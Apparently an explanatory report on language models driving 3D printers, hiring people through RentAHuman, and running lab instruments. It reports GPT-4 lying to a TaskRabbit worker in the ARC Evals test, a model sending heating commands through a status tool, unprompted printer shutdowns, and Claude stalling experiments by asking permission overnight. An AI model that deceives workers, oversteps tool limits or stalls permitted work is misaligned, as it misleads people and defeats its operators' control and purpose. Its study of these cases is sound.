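The mix of files also makes the result look better than it is. The designers made 160 of the 200 files defective, and LLM-ADAM recognised nearly all of those. It was right about 175 files in total, so if it caught every defect, it cleared only 15 of the 40 good files. At that rate, a workshop checking 100 files, 90 of them good, would get about 56 false alarms, and its staff might soon stop reading the warnings. For a print that takes a day, an unnecessary check may still waste less than a failure.

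### Connecting a model to a printer

Many printers accept commands over a home network. A printer's API typically lets other software upload a file, start or cancel a job and read temperatures. An MCP server can offer each of these operations to a model as a tool.

Lydon built such a server, with 16 tools, for a Flashforge printer on a kitchen counter. The model can freely check temperatures, the file list and print progress. Tools that change something, such as those that start or stop a job, have tighter limits. Lydon did not trust any language model with "a hot nozzle and an open command channel".

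One tool passes raw codes to the printer, and at first its filter was fairly loose. Lydon twice caught the model trying to send M104, which sets the nozzle's temperature, in what was supposed to be a status query. The tool now accepts only codes that read information, so the server does not pass on any heating command the model writes.

While Lydon was writing about the project, a status request got no answer within eight seconds. The printer was busy but working normally, about 19 hours into a job, and its older interface kept responding. A model that treated the timeout as a breakdown and cancelled the job would have ruined most of a day's printing.

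A more general server covers seven printer systems, including Bambu Lab, OctoPrint and Klipper. Glama's *MCP 3D Printer Server* explains how it can also resize meshes and run a slicer. When an agent asks it to start a file already on the printer, the server takes these precautions:

1. It downloads the file and reads every temperature setting in it.
2. It compares those settings with limits for the machine and the plastic.
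3. It checks that the printer is ready.
4. It asks a person to confirm, through the MCP feature for questions during a call.
5. It starts a separate copy of the file it has checked, so a later change to the original makes no difference.

On three of the seven systems, the server cannot reliably download the stored file, so it blocks the print. The agent has to upload the file again through the server.

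A person answers this confirmation, so it is stronger than PostAgent's "userConfirmed" field, which the model fills in itself. The owner can still turn confirmation off in the server's settings, and an agent with permission to edit those settings might do the same. The setup instructions tell agents to leave confirmation on unless the user asks for a system that runs unattended.

The two servers handle cancelling differently. Lydon does not let the model use the stop command casually, since a mistake in the seventeenth hour of an 18-hour print would waste the whole job. The general server cancels jobs and turns off heaters without asking for confirmation. That seems right if the nozzle is dragging loose plastic around the bed, because waiting for an answer could make things worse. But it can ruin a good print if the model has misread it, and the server has no tool for pausing the job instead.

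Checking the file can't show whether the last part is still on the bed, and many home printers can't detect this either, so the person who confirms the job should look at the machine first. According to the documentation, choosing the wrong Bambu model can also drive the bed into the nozzle. Bambu printers have had the most testing, while nobody had reported trying the server on real hardware for three of the other systems. The next release is due to extend the full set of precautions to all seven systems.

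### Ordering from a print service

A user without a printer can order the part from a *print service*, a company that makes objects from uploaded designs and ships them. The service may also print in metal or powdered nylon, which few people can do at home.

Ordering a print from a service works much like sending a letter through a mail API, except that the agent uploads a design and chooses a material and quantity. The service's software and staff check that the design is printable, slice it and run the printer. The agent therefore needs no G-code and cannot overheat a nozzle, but it also cannot watch or correct the print. A custom part has little value to anyone else, so the last good time to cancel is usually before production begins.

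Size needs particular care because an STL file does not record its units. If the service reads the plate's 40 mm length as 40 inches, the plate becomes more than a metre long, and the high price will probably reveal the mistake. If the agent designs the plate in inches and the service reads the numbers as millimetres, the plate shrinks to less than 2 mm, and the price may not look wrong. The host program can catch both errors by comparing the dimensions in the quote with those in the user's request.

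### LLM-3D Print

A printer normally follows its G-code to the end, even if the part has come loose and the nozzle is extruding plastic into the air. In a *closed loop*, software observes the result of each action and uses it to choose the next. In *LLM-3D Print*, Jadhav, Pak and Barati Farimani (2024) built a closed loop around GPT-4o at Carnegie Mellon University. They cite earlier studies in which 20% of prints in PLA, a common plastic for home printing, failed.

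Other researchers had already trained neural networks to recognise bad prints. One project needed more than 120,000 labelled images to distinguish good prints from those with too much or too little plastic. Jadhav and colleagues gave GPT-4o no special training, relying instead on its general knowledge and on detailed prompts. They hoped the same system would work with other printers and defects.

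#### How the loop works

The researchers used an ordinary Creality printer and replaced its internal software with Klipper, which lets an outside computer control the machine. They mounted one camera above the bed and another in front. After each layer, the printer paused and moved its nozzle out of the way, and the cameras took pictures. Seven modules then shared the work:

| Module | Job |
|---|---|
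| Image analysis | Compares the new layer with the previous one and lists visible defects |
| Supervisor | Decides which module runs next and keeps a shared record |
| Information planner | Works out which printer settings could explain the defects |
| Information executor | Reads those settings through the printer's API |
| Solution planner | Chooses corrections |
| Solution executor | Sends the corrections to the printer |
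| Handoff | Resumes the print |

The executors used the loop of thoughts, actions and observations from *ReAct*. If the printer's reply was incomplete, they could send another request. All corrections went through Moonraker, Klipper's API, and could change the speed, temperature, fan or flow of plastic without altering the original file.

In one test, the system printed a wrench. Just before the ninth layer, the researchers changed the nozzle's height by hand rather than through the API, because the model might have found an API change in the list of recent commands. GPT-4o reported uneven plastic, stray threads and separating layers, but missed a blob that an expert had marked. It also recognised that its earlier corrections had only partly worked. It raised the flow of plastic from 105% to 110% of the normal rate. To reduce the threads, it made the printer pull filament back faster before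 moves.

Jadhav and colleagues compared GPT-4o's reports with those of an expert and 14 engineers. The model did well on the two most common problems, uneven plastic and stray threads. It was less reliable on warping, where a part's edges curl upwards. In the published layer-by-layer notes, the model reported warping on 11 layers, but the expert agreed on only three. A false report matters more in a closed loop than in a written inspection because it can lead to an unnecessary change.

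During the pauses, plastic also dripped from the waiting nozzle and formed threads when the nozzle returned. The researchers added a small cylinder beside the wrench, where the nozzle could get rid of the drips before it resumed printing. GPT-4o also adjusted the settings, but could not remove the threads completely.

#### Why the researchers removed some commands

At first the researchers gave GPT-4o the full documentation for the printer's software, which was too long for the model's context. The model also occasionally shut the printer down without being asked, usually when it misidentified a recurring error as a critical failure.

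Jadhav and colleagues replaced the documentation with a shorter list of commands. They left out shutdown, restart and permanent changes to the printer's software, but kept the ones for adjusting print quality. A wrong fan speed may spoil a layer, whereas a shutdown can lose the whole part. But the model then cannot turn the printer off in an emergency, so the printer's own protections or a person nearby would have to.

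In the solution planner's prompt, the researchers instructed the model not to heat the nozzle above 205 °C, but a model can fail to follow a prompt. The general MCP server checks temperatures against its limits in code, which is safer.

#### Time and strength

GPT-4o took 15 to 45 seconds to deal with each layer. For a part with 200 layers, that adds

200 × 15 s = 50 minutes to 200 × 45 s = 150 minutes.

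This delay is long for a one-hour print but more tolerable for a 20-hour one. Jadhav and colleagues suggest checking less often. Checking after every fifth layer would cut the delay to between 10 and 30 minutes, but a defect could grow for four layers before the next check.

The later journal version of the study includes compression tests. Fabbaloo's *LLM Agents Step Into The 3D Printer Control Loop* (2026) reports how much more load the corrected parts could take:

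| Shape | Maximum load compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Square structure | 5 times |
| Auxetic structure, which becomes narrower when squeezed | 2.5 times |
| Hexagonal cell | 1.6 times |
| Hemisphere | 1.3 times |

The baseline was weak because the team deliberately fitted a 1 mm nozzle to printers whose usual settings assume a smaller one. Fabbaloo notes that this makes the default settings less reliable. For the wrench and a print with raised lettering, the researchers had also cut the flow of plastic by 25% after the first layer. An experienced user would have adjusted the settings for the nozzle before starting. The results are good evidence that GPT-4o can correct a badly configured printer, but a well-configured one has much less room for improvement, so its parts are unlikely to become five times stronger.

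### Firearm parts

A 3D printer can make gun parts as easily as toy parts. The developer of the language model, a print service or the maker of the printer could refuse a job for gun parts.

Developers of the leading models generally prohibit people from using them to make weapons, and they train the models to refuse. Refusal works best when a user asks for a gun part by name. It is harder when the user gives only dimensions, because many gun parts resemble ordinary hardware. Lieb (2026) points out in *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* that designs are available online, so a user could give an agent a downloaded file and ask it only to slice and print it. The general MCP server's precautions concern heat and the state of the printer, not the purpose of the object.

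A print service is better placed to notice a suspicious design because it receives the whole design before production, its staff can inspect anything that looks suspicious, and it has the customer's name and delivery address. These safeguards are absent when people use their own printers.

US states have therefore begun to regulate the printers themselves. About a third of states already restricted homemade guns without serial numbers, but those laws applied to the people who made them. Lieb describes a New York law, the first of its kind, that could require printers sold for homes and businesses to include technology that blocks the printing of gun parts. In June 2026 California was considering a similar bill. Amir (2026) reported in *California moves to ban the sale of 3D printers* that the bill would ban the sale of printers without a "firearm blueprint detection algorithm".

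California has since adopted its rule. *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the law exempts existing machines and that its main requirement cannot take effect until ASTM, an organisation that writes technical standards, has acted. As of October 2026, the law therefore did not yet require any printer to block anything.

Supporters of these laws point to the growing number of homemade guns. Lieb cites a Justice Department report on privately made guns that turned up in crimes. Federal authorities received about 1,600 of them in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. The report does not give the number made with 3D printers, so we can't use these figures to estimate how much a printer-level block would achieve.

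The technical objection is more serious. In *Why US States Are Pursuing 3D Printer Gun-Detection Laws*, Stevenson (2026) accepts that a printer could recognise particular shapes, but argues that people would find countless ways around the detection and calls reliable blocking basically impossible. Stevenson writes for the 3D-printing trade, which has its own reasons to oppose the laws, but how printers work supports part of the argument. Jignasu and colleagues explain that G-code contains no information about what an object is for. A printer would have to reconstruct the shape from thousands of nozzle movements and then guess its purpose.

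A strict detector would also reject harmless parts, and Udinmwen raises the possibility that it could mistake ordinary machine components for gun parts. If an agent were in charge of the print, it might receive only an error message and keep altering a harmless bracket until the printer accepted it.

Unlike a refusal by the model, a block in the printer would apply no matter which model, program or person sent the file. But it would take years to reach most users. Lieb quotes an industry estimate of more than 3 million 3D printers worldwide, and California's rule does not require changes to printers people already own.

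## Hiring people through an API

Some jobs, such as clearing a finished part off a 3D printer's bed, need a person. People can also travel, make sense of vague instructions and refuse to do something that looks wrong. A model that can hire people therefore has a more versatile actuator than any printer. It uses tool calls to an online marketplace to search workers' profiles, post a task, arrange payment and receive proof of the work, such as a photograph.

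### The TaskRabbit test

The best-known early example comes from a safety test of GPT-4 before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. The testers, ARC Evals, had the model hire a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. OpenAI published a short excerpt, which the press covered. Boing Boing's *GPT 4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* (2023) described the model as trying to get into a website and going to TaskRabbit for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots.

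The testers' own account, ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, shows that they gave the model a lot of help:

| Stage | What the model did | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | Nothing yet | Told it to hire a person to open an account with 2Captcha, a paid CAPTCHA-solving service; supplied a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with $250 |
| Hiring | Wrote the job description, offered $20 and chose a worker | Typed and clicked in the browser on the model's instructions, and described each page in text |
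| First CAPTCHA at login | Planned to pass it to another copy of itself | Replaced this plan with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs |
| Second CAPTCHA | Told the worker it was not a robot but had a vision impairment | Continued to act as the browser |
| End | Left a five-star review and a 10% tip, then returned to the login page | Stopped the test because the CAPTCHA had expired |

The worker opened the account with an email address and password that the model had sent, so the model obtained the account it had been prompted to get, but it never managed to log in. The idea of hiring somebody also came from the prompt. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. Nobody had suggested this lie, although the prompt had given the model a false name to use.

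The test is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 could organise a job by itself, and better evidence that it would deceive a worker to finish one. ARC Evals said it allowed help with seemingly trivial obstacles to explore abilities just beyond those of current models. It stopped giving this help in later tests.

### How an agent uses RentAHuman

TaskRabbit was designed for human customers, so the model needed a browser or a researcher to browse on its behalf. RentAHuman, launched in February 2026, lets agents connect directly. Its founder, Alexander Liteplo, talks of turning humans into API endpoints, the addresses to which programs send requests. Requesters can use its website, an API for their own programs, or an MCP server.

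Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp* reproduces the company's guide to the MCP server. Suppose a wheelchair user asks an assistant whether a café has a step at its door. The agent can open its own account with a name and an email address, or generate a code that a person enters to link the agent to an existing account. It can then search profiles by skill and hourly rate and message somebody directly, or post a public task, which RentAHuman calls a *bounty*:

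```json
{
  "name": "create_bounty",
  "arguments": {
    "agentType": "other",
    "title": "Photograph a café entrance",
    "description": "Take one photo today showing whether there is a step at the door of ...",
    "estimatedHours": 0.5,
    "priceType": "fixed",
    "price": 15,
    "spotsAvailable": 1
  }
}
```

People apply, and the agent accepts one of them. If the agent wants to hire a particular person, a standard account gets a link to a checkout page, so a person usually still has to pay by card. RentAHuman holds the payment in *escrow* until the work is done. The worker sends the photo, and the agent or its owner approves it or opens a dispute. A dispute freezes the money until the company's staff decide.

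A small mistake in the call can send people to the wrong place or send too many people. The last input accepts any number from 1 to 500, so a model that wrote 10 could hire ten people to photograph the same door. The agent can cancel a listing, but by then an applicant may already have travelled to the café.

Escrow also has a time limit. In the guide's example, a job has a deadline of 1 April, and the money goes to the worker on 3 April if the hirer does nothing. This protects workers if an agent stops responding, but it also means they get paid for a photo of the wrong café if nobody checks it.

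Each installation of the server has a cryptographic key, which the company says makes it impossible to impersonate an agent. The key can show that two messages came from the same holder, but not who that holder is. The server also has tools for creating more identities and switching between them.

### 303 listings from February 2026

Researchers collected 303 listings posted on RentAHuman between 5 and 20 February 2026. Requesters posted 204 of them through the website and 99 (32.7%) through the API or the MCP server.

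Posting through a programmatic channel does not prove that an AI acted alone, because a person can use the API with a short script, or dictate a listing to an assistant and approve it before it goes out. The count can also miss software that posts through a website account, since it looks like a person, so the researchers treat 32.7% as a lower bound for automated posting.

They also looked for other traces of software. The typical gap between programmatic listings was 240 seconds, compared with 2,021 seconds between listings on the website. One MCP account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, under the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor". Some listings told workers to submit results to an address that always refers to the computer using it. A worker elsewhere could not have reached the intended computer that way, so probably nobody had read the instructions before posting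 them. These are convincing signs of automation, but an ordinary script could leave most of them without a language model.

Two coders read the listings and identified six kinds of abuse, which a requester could buy for a median of $25 per worker:

| Kind of abuse | Listings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 12 | Phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours |
| Account fraud | 8 | Opening email accounts in bulk |
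| Social media manipulation | 5 | Following an account for $1, with 500 places |
| Referral fraud | 5 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through the requester's link |
| Impersonation | 4 | Attending job interviews as somebody else for $60 an hour |
| Evading login checks | 1 | Helping with one-time passcodes |

The coders agreed closely on these categories (kappa = 0.81), but the largest one is the most debatable. A company that publishes a map has an innocent reason to check a library's hours. Another listing, from an MCP account called "Clawdia", asked someone to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold drink. The coders counted it as relevant to security, but it could equally have been a joke or a treat. The impersonation and account-fraud listings are much less ambiguous.

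The researchers then tested seven simple filters, such as ones for keywords about creating accounts and for low-paid tasks open to many workers. Together these caught 51 abusive listings and one harmless one. But the researchers wrote the filters after labelling the same listings, so the filters would probably do worse on new ones. The six categories also add up to 35 listings, not 51, so the test must have used a broader definition of abuse. The results still suggest that simple filters could have caught the crudest cases, such as requests for 100 accounts with shared passwords, which stayed up until they ended.

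### Proof of completed work

A host program that hires a person has to rely on whatever evidence the person sends, whereas a lamp's API reports the result when the program dims the lamp. The program can check that a photo has enough pixels, but a sharp photo may show the wrong café or have been taken last year. A cautious requester might ask for the worker's location, a video or a second visit, but these requests take up more of the worker's time or intrude on their privacy.

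In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 981 listings collected on 31 May 2026, all but one from RentAHuman. Two coders read each listing, and a third resolved their disagreements. Removing advertisements and other posts that offered no task left 779 listings. Posters asked for written confirmation in nearly 58% of these, proof of the worker's identity in 31% and video in 27%. In 24%, the worker had to use an outside account, such as a social media profile.

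YeckehZaare also rated each of the 779 listings from 0 to 5 by how much it demanded, and more than half scored 4 or 5. The researcher devised the scale, and workers have not yet tested it. The coding also did not separate proof of a task from the task itself, so a video of household chores, for example, could count as proof even if a robotics company was paying for the video.

An automatic first pass using keyword rules flagged only 10.4% of the listings that asked for proof of identity. This is another reason to be cautious about the seven filters from February.

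RentAHuman's records label some requesters as agents or bots. YeckehZaare compared 72 such listings, one of them from a rival site, with 676 that carried a human label:

| Requirement | All 779 listings | Agent or bot label | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action in the physical world | 48.5% | 75.0% | 44.7% |
| Photo | 37.1% | 56.9% | 35.1% |
| Repeated work or checks | 19.4% | 38.9% | 17.3% |
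| Proof of a purchase or balance | 10.3% | 13.9% | 9.5% |
| Proof of location | 10.7% | 2.8% | 11.7% |

It makes sense that agents would hire people mainly for physical work, since they can do many online tasks themselves. But the 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names, and half came from one name, which also appeared on 13 listings with a human label. Without that name, repeated checks became rarer in the agent group (8.3%) than in the human group (16.6%).

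YeckehZaare also found that 75.0% of agent-labelled listings required at least one of physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55.3% of human-labelled ones. Physical action was required in the same 75.0% of agent-labelled listings, so the other two requirements added nothing to that figure. YeckehZaare chose this comparison after seeing the data and calls the result a hypothesis.

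The labels are unreliable because requesters can choose their own. In the February sample, 300 of the 303 listings carried a "human" label, including every listing posted through the API or MCP server.

### Registered users and available work

The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reported the founder's claim of 10,000 users within 48 hours. In *RentAHuman*, a profile by the company's investor, Y Combinator, Liteplo claims 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks. By July 2026 RentAHuman claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups, and its homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles.

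If these figures are right, well over half of these people joined in the first two weeks. The figures count everyone who signed up, whether or not they found work. The May sample contains 779 tasks, about one for every thousand profiles, and requesters had already cancelled 404 of them. In February, 303 listings attracted nearly 30,000 applications, but requesters recorded fewer than 1% of the advertised places as filled. A few listings with hundreds of places strongly affect that percentage.

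Neither study covered the whole site. Semafor, citing WIRED magazine, reported more than 11,000 job ads in February. Some of the difference may come from counting places instead of listings, but incomplete searches could also explain it. The claimed revenue works out at four cents per user per month. Recurring revenue usually means subscriptions, so this figure is weak evidence of what workers earn. Among rival sites, Human Pages had one listing in May and GoHireHumans had none.

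WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered to work for $20 an hour, then for $5, but got no job offers at either rate. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, Rogers then applied for a $110 job delivering flowers to Anthropic, and an agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. devby reports that the delivery turned out to be a human user's marketing stunt. For another job, Rogers paid for a taxi to collect flyers that were not there.

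Semafor describes an agent that, while helping to run a convention, detected that the beer was running low and paid someone to bring more. RentAHuman says it has supplied people to work for an AI-managed laundromat, take photographs inside shops and record household chores to train robots. The company argues that AI will increase the demand for human work because software can plan such jobs but can't do them.

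That argument is strongest for short local tasks that aren't worth a trip for the person who needs them done, such as checking the café door. A worker already in the street could do it in a minute, and an agent could handle the messages and payment, which might otherwise cost more than the task. There is little evidence that this is happening on a large scale. RentAHuman also keeps its continuing data-collection programmes out of the MCP server, so agents cannot order them there. Its homepage now promotes street signs, design comparisons and user tests, which human customers can buy directly. The company may well create useful work, but much of it could come from people and businesses, with agents as a minority of the customers.

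### Liability, consent and pay

In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent, and the Law Isn't* (2026), an Iranian lawyer asks who a worker's contract is with when an AI agent does the hiring. An agent has no legal identity, so a worker who wants to claim unpaid wages has to pursue the developer, the account owner or the platform. The lawyer argues that no contract or labour law was written for this arrangement.

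In the United States, 49 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) explains that the act lets customers reverse some transactions after an agent's error, and that companies cannot remove this right through their terms. The right is more useful for a mistaken online purchase than for an errand, because the worker cannot recover time already spent.

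Kim (2026) writes that courts and legislators have yet to decide who is responsible when an agent injures its user or somebody else, and expects companies' terms of service to govern the matter first. Those terms can bind a worker who accepts them, but they offer little protection to a bystander whom the worker photographs, because the bystander never agreed to them.

A worker might also be an employee. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber's drivers were entitled to the minimum wage, largely because the company controlled their work closely. JURIST reports that an Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026. An agent that dictates every step and allows no judgement strengthens the case for employment, but the case is weaker for someone who takes a single $15 photograph than for a driver who works all week.

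Workers can agree to a task only on the basis of the information in its listing. The TaskRabbit worker asked a direct question and was lied to. On RentAHuman, nearly every February listing carried a human label, which would have misled anyone who preferred not to work for software. Requesters also don't have to explain in a listing what they will do with an identity document or a video of someone's home.

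Workers can complete a task and still not be paid. One of the February researchers applied for a task to follow an Instagram page, followed it and submitted a screenshot. The requester never accepted the application, so no payment was due. The researchers suspect that this is common, because 35 of the 37 listings marked as completed had no filled places. A single trial can't establish that, and some requesters may have closed listings without using the site's process. The researchers suggest requiring requesters to pay for or formally reject the work before closing a task that people have applied for.

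Other workers are blocked before they can apply. When the lawyer in JURIST signed up from Iran, RentAHuman said that bounties were not available there. People with few other sources of foreign income might gain most from such a market, but many lack a bank account that can receive the money.

### Harmless errands in a harmful plan

Unlike a printer, a hired person can refuse a task that looks wrong. This safeguard fails if the worker sees only a small part of the plan. In JURIST's example, somebody asks an agent to find out another person's daily routine. The agent hires one worker to note when that person leaves a building, a second to photograph another address, and a third to record which car is parked outside a house at night. Each worker reports one ordinary fact, and only the agent and its user can connect the three to the same victim.

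People could already divide a plan this way, but an agent makes it easier because it can write and manage hundreds of small tasks. The agent may also decide how to divide the plan after receiving only a broad goal. That complicates criminal liability, which generally depends on what somebody intended, knew or recklessly ignored. The user in this example clearly intended to track the victim, but the case is harder if the user set an innocent goal and the agent chose an unlawful way to reach it.

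Filters that read one listing at a time would miss such a plan because nothing in any single listing is wrong. The platform could compare all the tasks from one account and look for repeated addresses or names, but this would be harder if the agent spread its errands over several accounts. The whole plan might then appear only in the agent's context. The model could refuse at that point, or the host program could require a person to approve each hire, but neither would help if the person approving was the one who wanted the victim followed.

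## Laboratory instruments, household devices and robots

A person hired for an errand can act on a vague instruction, but a machine accepts only the commands its maker built in, and these differ between kinds of machine.

| Machine | What the model sends | What handles the details | Typical wait for a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory instrument | A protocol or experimental design | The laboratory's control software | Hours |
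| Household device | A new setting | A controller inside the device | Seconds for a lamp, longer for a heated room |
| Robot arm | The name of a skill, or a short program | A motion controller | Seconds for each movement |

Of these devices, a robot arm depends most on a controller besides the language model, because its motors need new instructions continuously, often hundreds of times a second. A 3D printer could pause after each layer while GPT-4o chose corrections, but an arm that is losing its grip on a brick cannot wait that long. The language model therefore usually leaves the movement to the other controller.

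### Laboratory protocols

A laboratory protocol lists the steps of an experiment, including how much of each liquid to mix, how long to heat the mixture and what to measure. Many liquid-handling robots accept protocols as computer code, which a language model can write.

Coscientist, a system built around GPT-4 at Carnegie Mellon University, was an early demonstration of a language model controlling laboratory equipment. It was published in *Nature* in December 2023, according to R&D World. GPT-4 could search the web and the equipment's documentation, run calculations and send code to a liquid-handling robot. Asked to carry out two well-known reactions that join carbon atoms, it found suitable conditions, worked out the volumes and wrote the code, though people still moved the plates by hand. The first version of the code contained a wrong command for the module that heats and shakes the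 plate, which GPT-4 corrected after consulting the documentation. Chemical analysis later detected both products.

Zhu and Cai regard experiments like this as good evidence that a task is feasible with one set of equipment. Such experiments are weaker evidence about rare hazards or repeated unattended runs.

A protocol that loads correctly can also fail when a robot runs it. AutoLabs, a later system for writing protocols, was tested on five experiments. Its final version loaded valid instructions every time for the first four, but R&D World reports that the physical robot could fully carry out only two of the five.

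### GPT-5 and the protein plates

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins using extract from broken-open cells instead of living cells. The mixture contains the extract, DNA that encodes the protein, and many salts, sugars and other ingredients. Small changes in the recipe can greatly change the yield.

Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had GPT-5 search for cheaper recipes. Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston carried out the experiments. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can estimate the yield from the brightness. Each round worked like this:

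1. GPT-5 designed plates, which are plastic trays with 384 small wells. A plate tested 78 mixtures in four wells each, alongside controls.
2. A program checked each design's layout, controls, ingredients and volumes. GPT-5 wrote twice as many designs as the laboratory needed because some failed the check.
3. Ginkgo's software turned the approved designs into instructions for the instruments, and robot arms and a track moved the plates between them.
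4. The mixtures usually stood at 30 °C for 20 hours, and then an instrument measured their brightness.
5. GPT-5 received the results, wrote a notebook entry about them and designed the next plates.

GPT-5 chose what went into the wells but never controlled an instrument directly. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the protocols that ran the machines, so the model kept working on biology and the laboratory didn't have to debug code GPT-5 had written for the machines.

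| Round | Plates | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | GPT-5 started without any earlier results |
| 1 | 32 | GPT-5 used the results of round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | Staff began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | GPT-5 gained internet access, analysis tools and a rival team's paper; staff improved the DNA and cell extract |
| 4 | 62 | Much the same method as round 3 |
| 5 | 128 | Staff had designs ranked against criteria written by experts |

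The 480 plates took six months. Smith and colleagues report a total of 29,527 different mixtures, but their figures for the separate rounds add up to 28,008. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports 580 plates and more than 36,000 mixtures for the whole project.

#### The 40% saving

The cheapest recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the best published one at $698. The earlier figure comes from dividing the cost of a litre of mixture by the protein it produces:

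$1,676 ÷ 2.4 g ≈ $698 per gram.

GPT-5's recipe produced 3.04 g of protein per litre at $422 per gram, so a litre must have cost about $1,283. The mixture was therefore about 23% cheaper, and it produced 27% more protein.

It is hard to tell how much of this saving came from GPT-5. Smith and colleagues took the $698 figure from the rival team's publication, so they were comparing results from two laboratories. The largest improvement also came in round 3, when GPT-5 got new tools and the rival team's paper. Ginkgo's staff had improved the DNA and cell extract just before this, and Smith and colleagues did not test these changes separately.

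The $422 result also comes from small tubes that people prepared by hand. The same recipe produced only 0.29 g per litre in the 384-well plates used in GPT-5's search, probably because less oxygen reaches the liquid there. Another recipe cost slightly more, at $430 per gram in tubes, but produced 0.72 g per litre in the plates, nearly three times the rival recipe's estimated 0.25 g. However, its results varied widely from well to well.

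#### Errors and the work people did

In the first round, GPT-5 flagged from the data that yields varied widely between supposedly identical wells, with a typical spread of more than 40% of the average on some plates. Ginkgo's staff had to find and fix the cause. They tested the liquids by hand, diluted some so that the dispenser could measure them accurately, and changed others that were forming solids. The typical spread fell to 17%.

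At first GPT-5 received only the protein yields. From round 3 it also received records of dispensing errors and actual incubation times, which sometimes reached 30 hours when the laboratory was busy. Without those records, a model could easily attribute extra protein to a recipe when it came from ten more hours of incubation.

Two of the 480 plates had serious design faults. On one, GPT-5 changed the required amount of a base solution to make room for other ingredients, and the wells received too much liquid. Staff updated the checking program to prevent this. On the other, GPT-5's code divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting nanolitres to microlitres. It added only glucose and ribose to the wells, which made no protein. The impressive rate of two in 480 excludes designs that the checking program rejected.

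People also bought the ingredients GPT-5 suggested, prepared the liquids, and loaded and unloaded the machines. Smith and colleagues tried one of the recipes on twelve other proteins. They detected nine, but only six reached a yield high enough to see with a standard laboratory stain. OpenAI acknowledges that the savings may not carry over to other proteins or cell-free systems.

### Instruments from different makers

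Ginkgo already had software that could run all its instruments together, but many laboratories have equipment from several makers, each with its own program. On 27 August 2026 Anthropic previewed the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), which gives each device a driver with simple commands such as "read the temperature" or "set the temperature". The driver also supplies facts that a model could not get from the code, such as the weight of a robot arm, and lists the safety limits it will enforce. An agent can reach the drivers through MCP, typed commands or a program.

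A model can still misinterpret what a driver reports. At the drug company Genentech, Claude used MHS to run a test that measures protein in a liquid. Bubbles in the samples caused errors. According to Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D*, Claude mistook these errors for software failures and at first responded in a way that made more foam. noze's *Model Hardware Standard* explains that Claude kept retrying in the same well, which stirred up the liquid. Every command had reached the instruments correctly. After the researchers explained the cause, Claude moved to clean wells and mixed less for the rest of the run.

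Some instruments also need a faster response than a language model can give. QuEra builds quantum computers whose lasers must hold an extremely precise frequency. Its staff had spent two to three weeks writing a program to recover that frequency after a disturbance, but the program could handle only the failures they had thought of.

QuEra then gave Claude a test laser. Claude tried recovery methods, studied the results and rewrote the program over hundreds of failures. In eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Automate Quantum Computer Laser Controls*, QuEra reports that the finished program recovered from 695 of 700 disturbances, usually in under six seconds, while an expert can take five to ten minutes. National Taiwan University's *vol.73 NewsLetter Sep 2026* (2026) adds that people can inspect the whole program and that it runs without the model. Claude's slowness therefore affected only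 development.

According to noze, Claude often stopped to ask for permission before steps it considered slightly risky, so some experiments sat idle overnight. Claude also could not diagnose faults in the laser's physical parts.

A stop command needs to bypass any commands waiting in a queue. MBF Bioscience is testing an MHS driver for microscopes that does this by sending an emergency stop straight to the hardware. The driver also checks the whole configuration before a recording starts and allows few changes during the recording.

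### Household devices

A household device needs much less information from the model than a laboratory does. To warm a bedroom, the model only has to set the heater's target to 21 °C, and a thermostat controls when the heat switches on and off.

A heater may accept a new target of 21 °C at once, but the room warms slowly and may never reach that temperature if a window is open. A model that reads back the heater's target gets only the number it just wrote. To check whether the request worked, the host program has to run the model again later so that it can read a room thermometer.

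In *Words to World*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of task in a simulated home with six rooms and 39 devices, which they adapted from the SimuHome simulator. The model could inspect rooms and devices, change settings, and look up how each device affects temperature, humidity, light and air quality. It could also schedule a series of actions and cancel them before they ran. If the model ran a series immediately and a step failed, the simulator did not undo the earlier steps.

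Some tasks included broken devices, safety locks or conflicting goals, but timing caused many of the problems. Fifteen tasks had timing requirements, such as running a device for a set period or reaching a condition by a deadline. Claude Opus 5 met all the timing requirements in ten of them, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex program, each did so in eight. The models often scheduled actions correctly, but the device was in the wrong state at the next check or the room did not reach its target. Having the host program schedule a measurement with every delayed action would probably help.

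### Choosing skills and writing control code

Two Google projects from 2022, SayCan and Code as Policies, introduced different ways for a language model to direct a robot.

SayCan is the project, covered in Mialon and colleagues' survey, in which a robot picked skills that were both useful and feasible. The language model estimated the usefulness of each skill on a fixed list, and a separate model, trained on robot experience, estimated its chance of success in the robot's current position. SayCan multiplied the two:

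score = usefulness for the request × chance of success now.

Suppose somebody asks for help with a spill and the sponge is in another room. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success now | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
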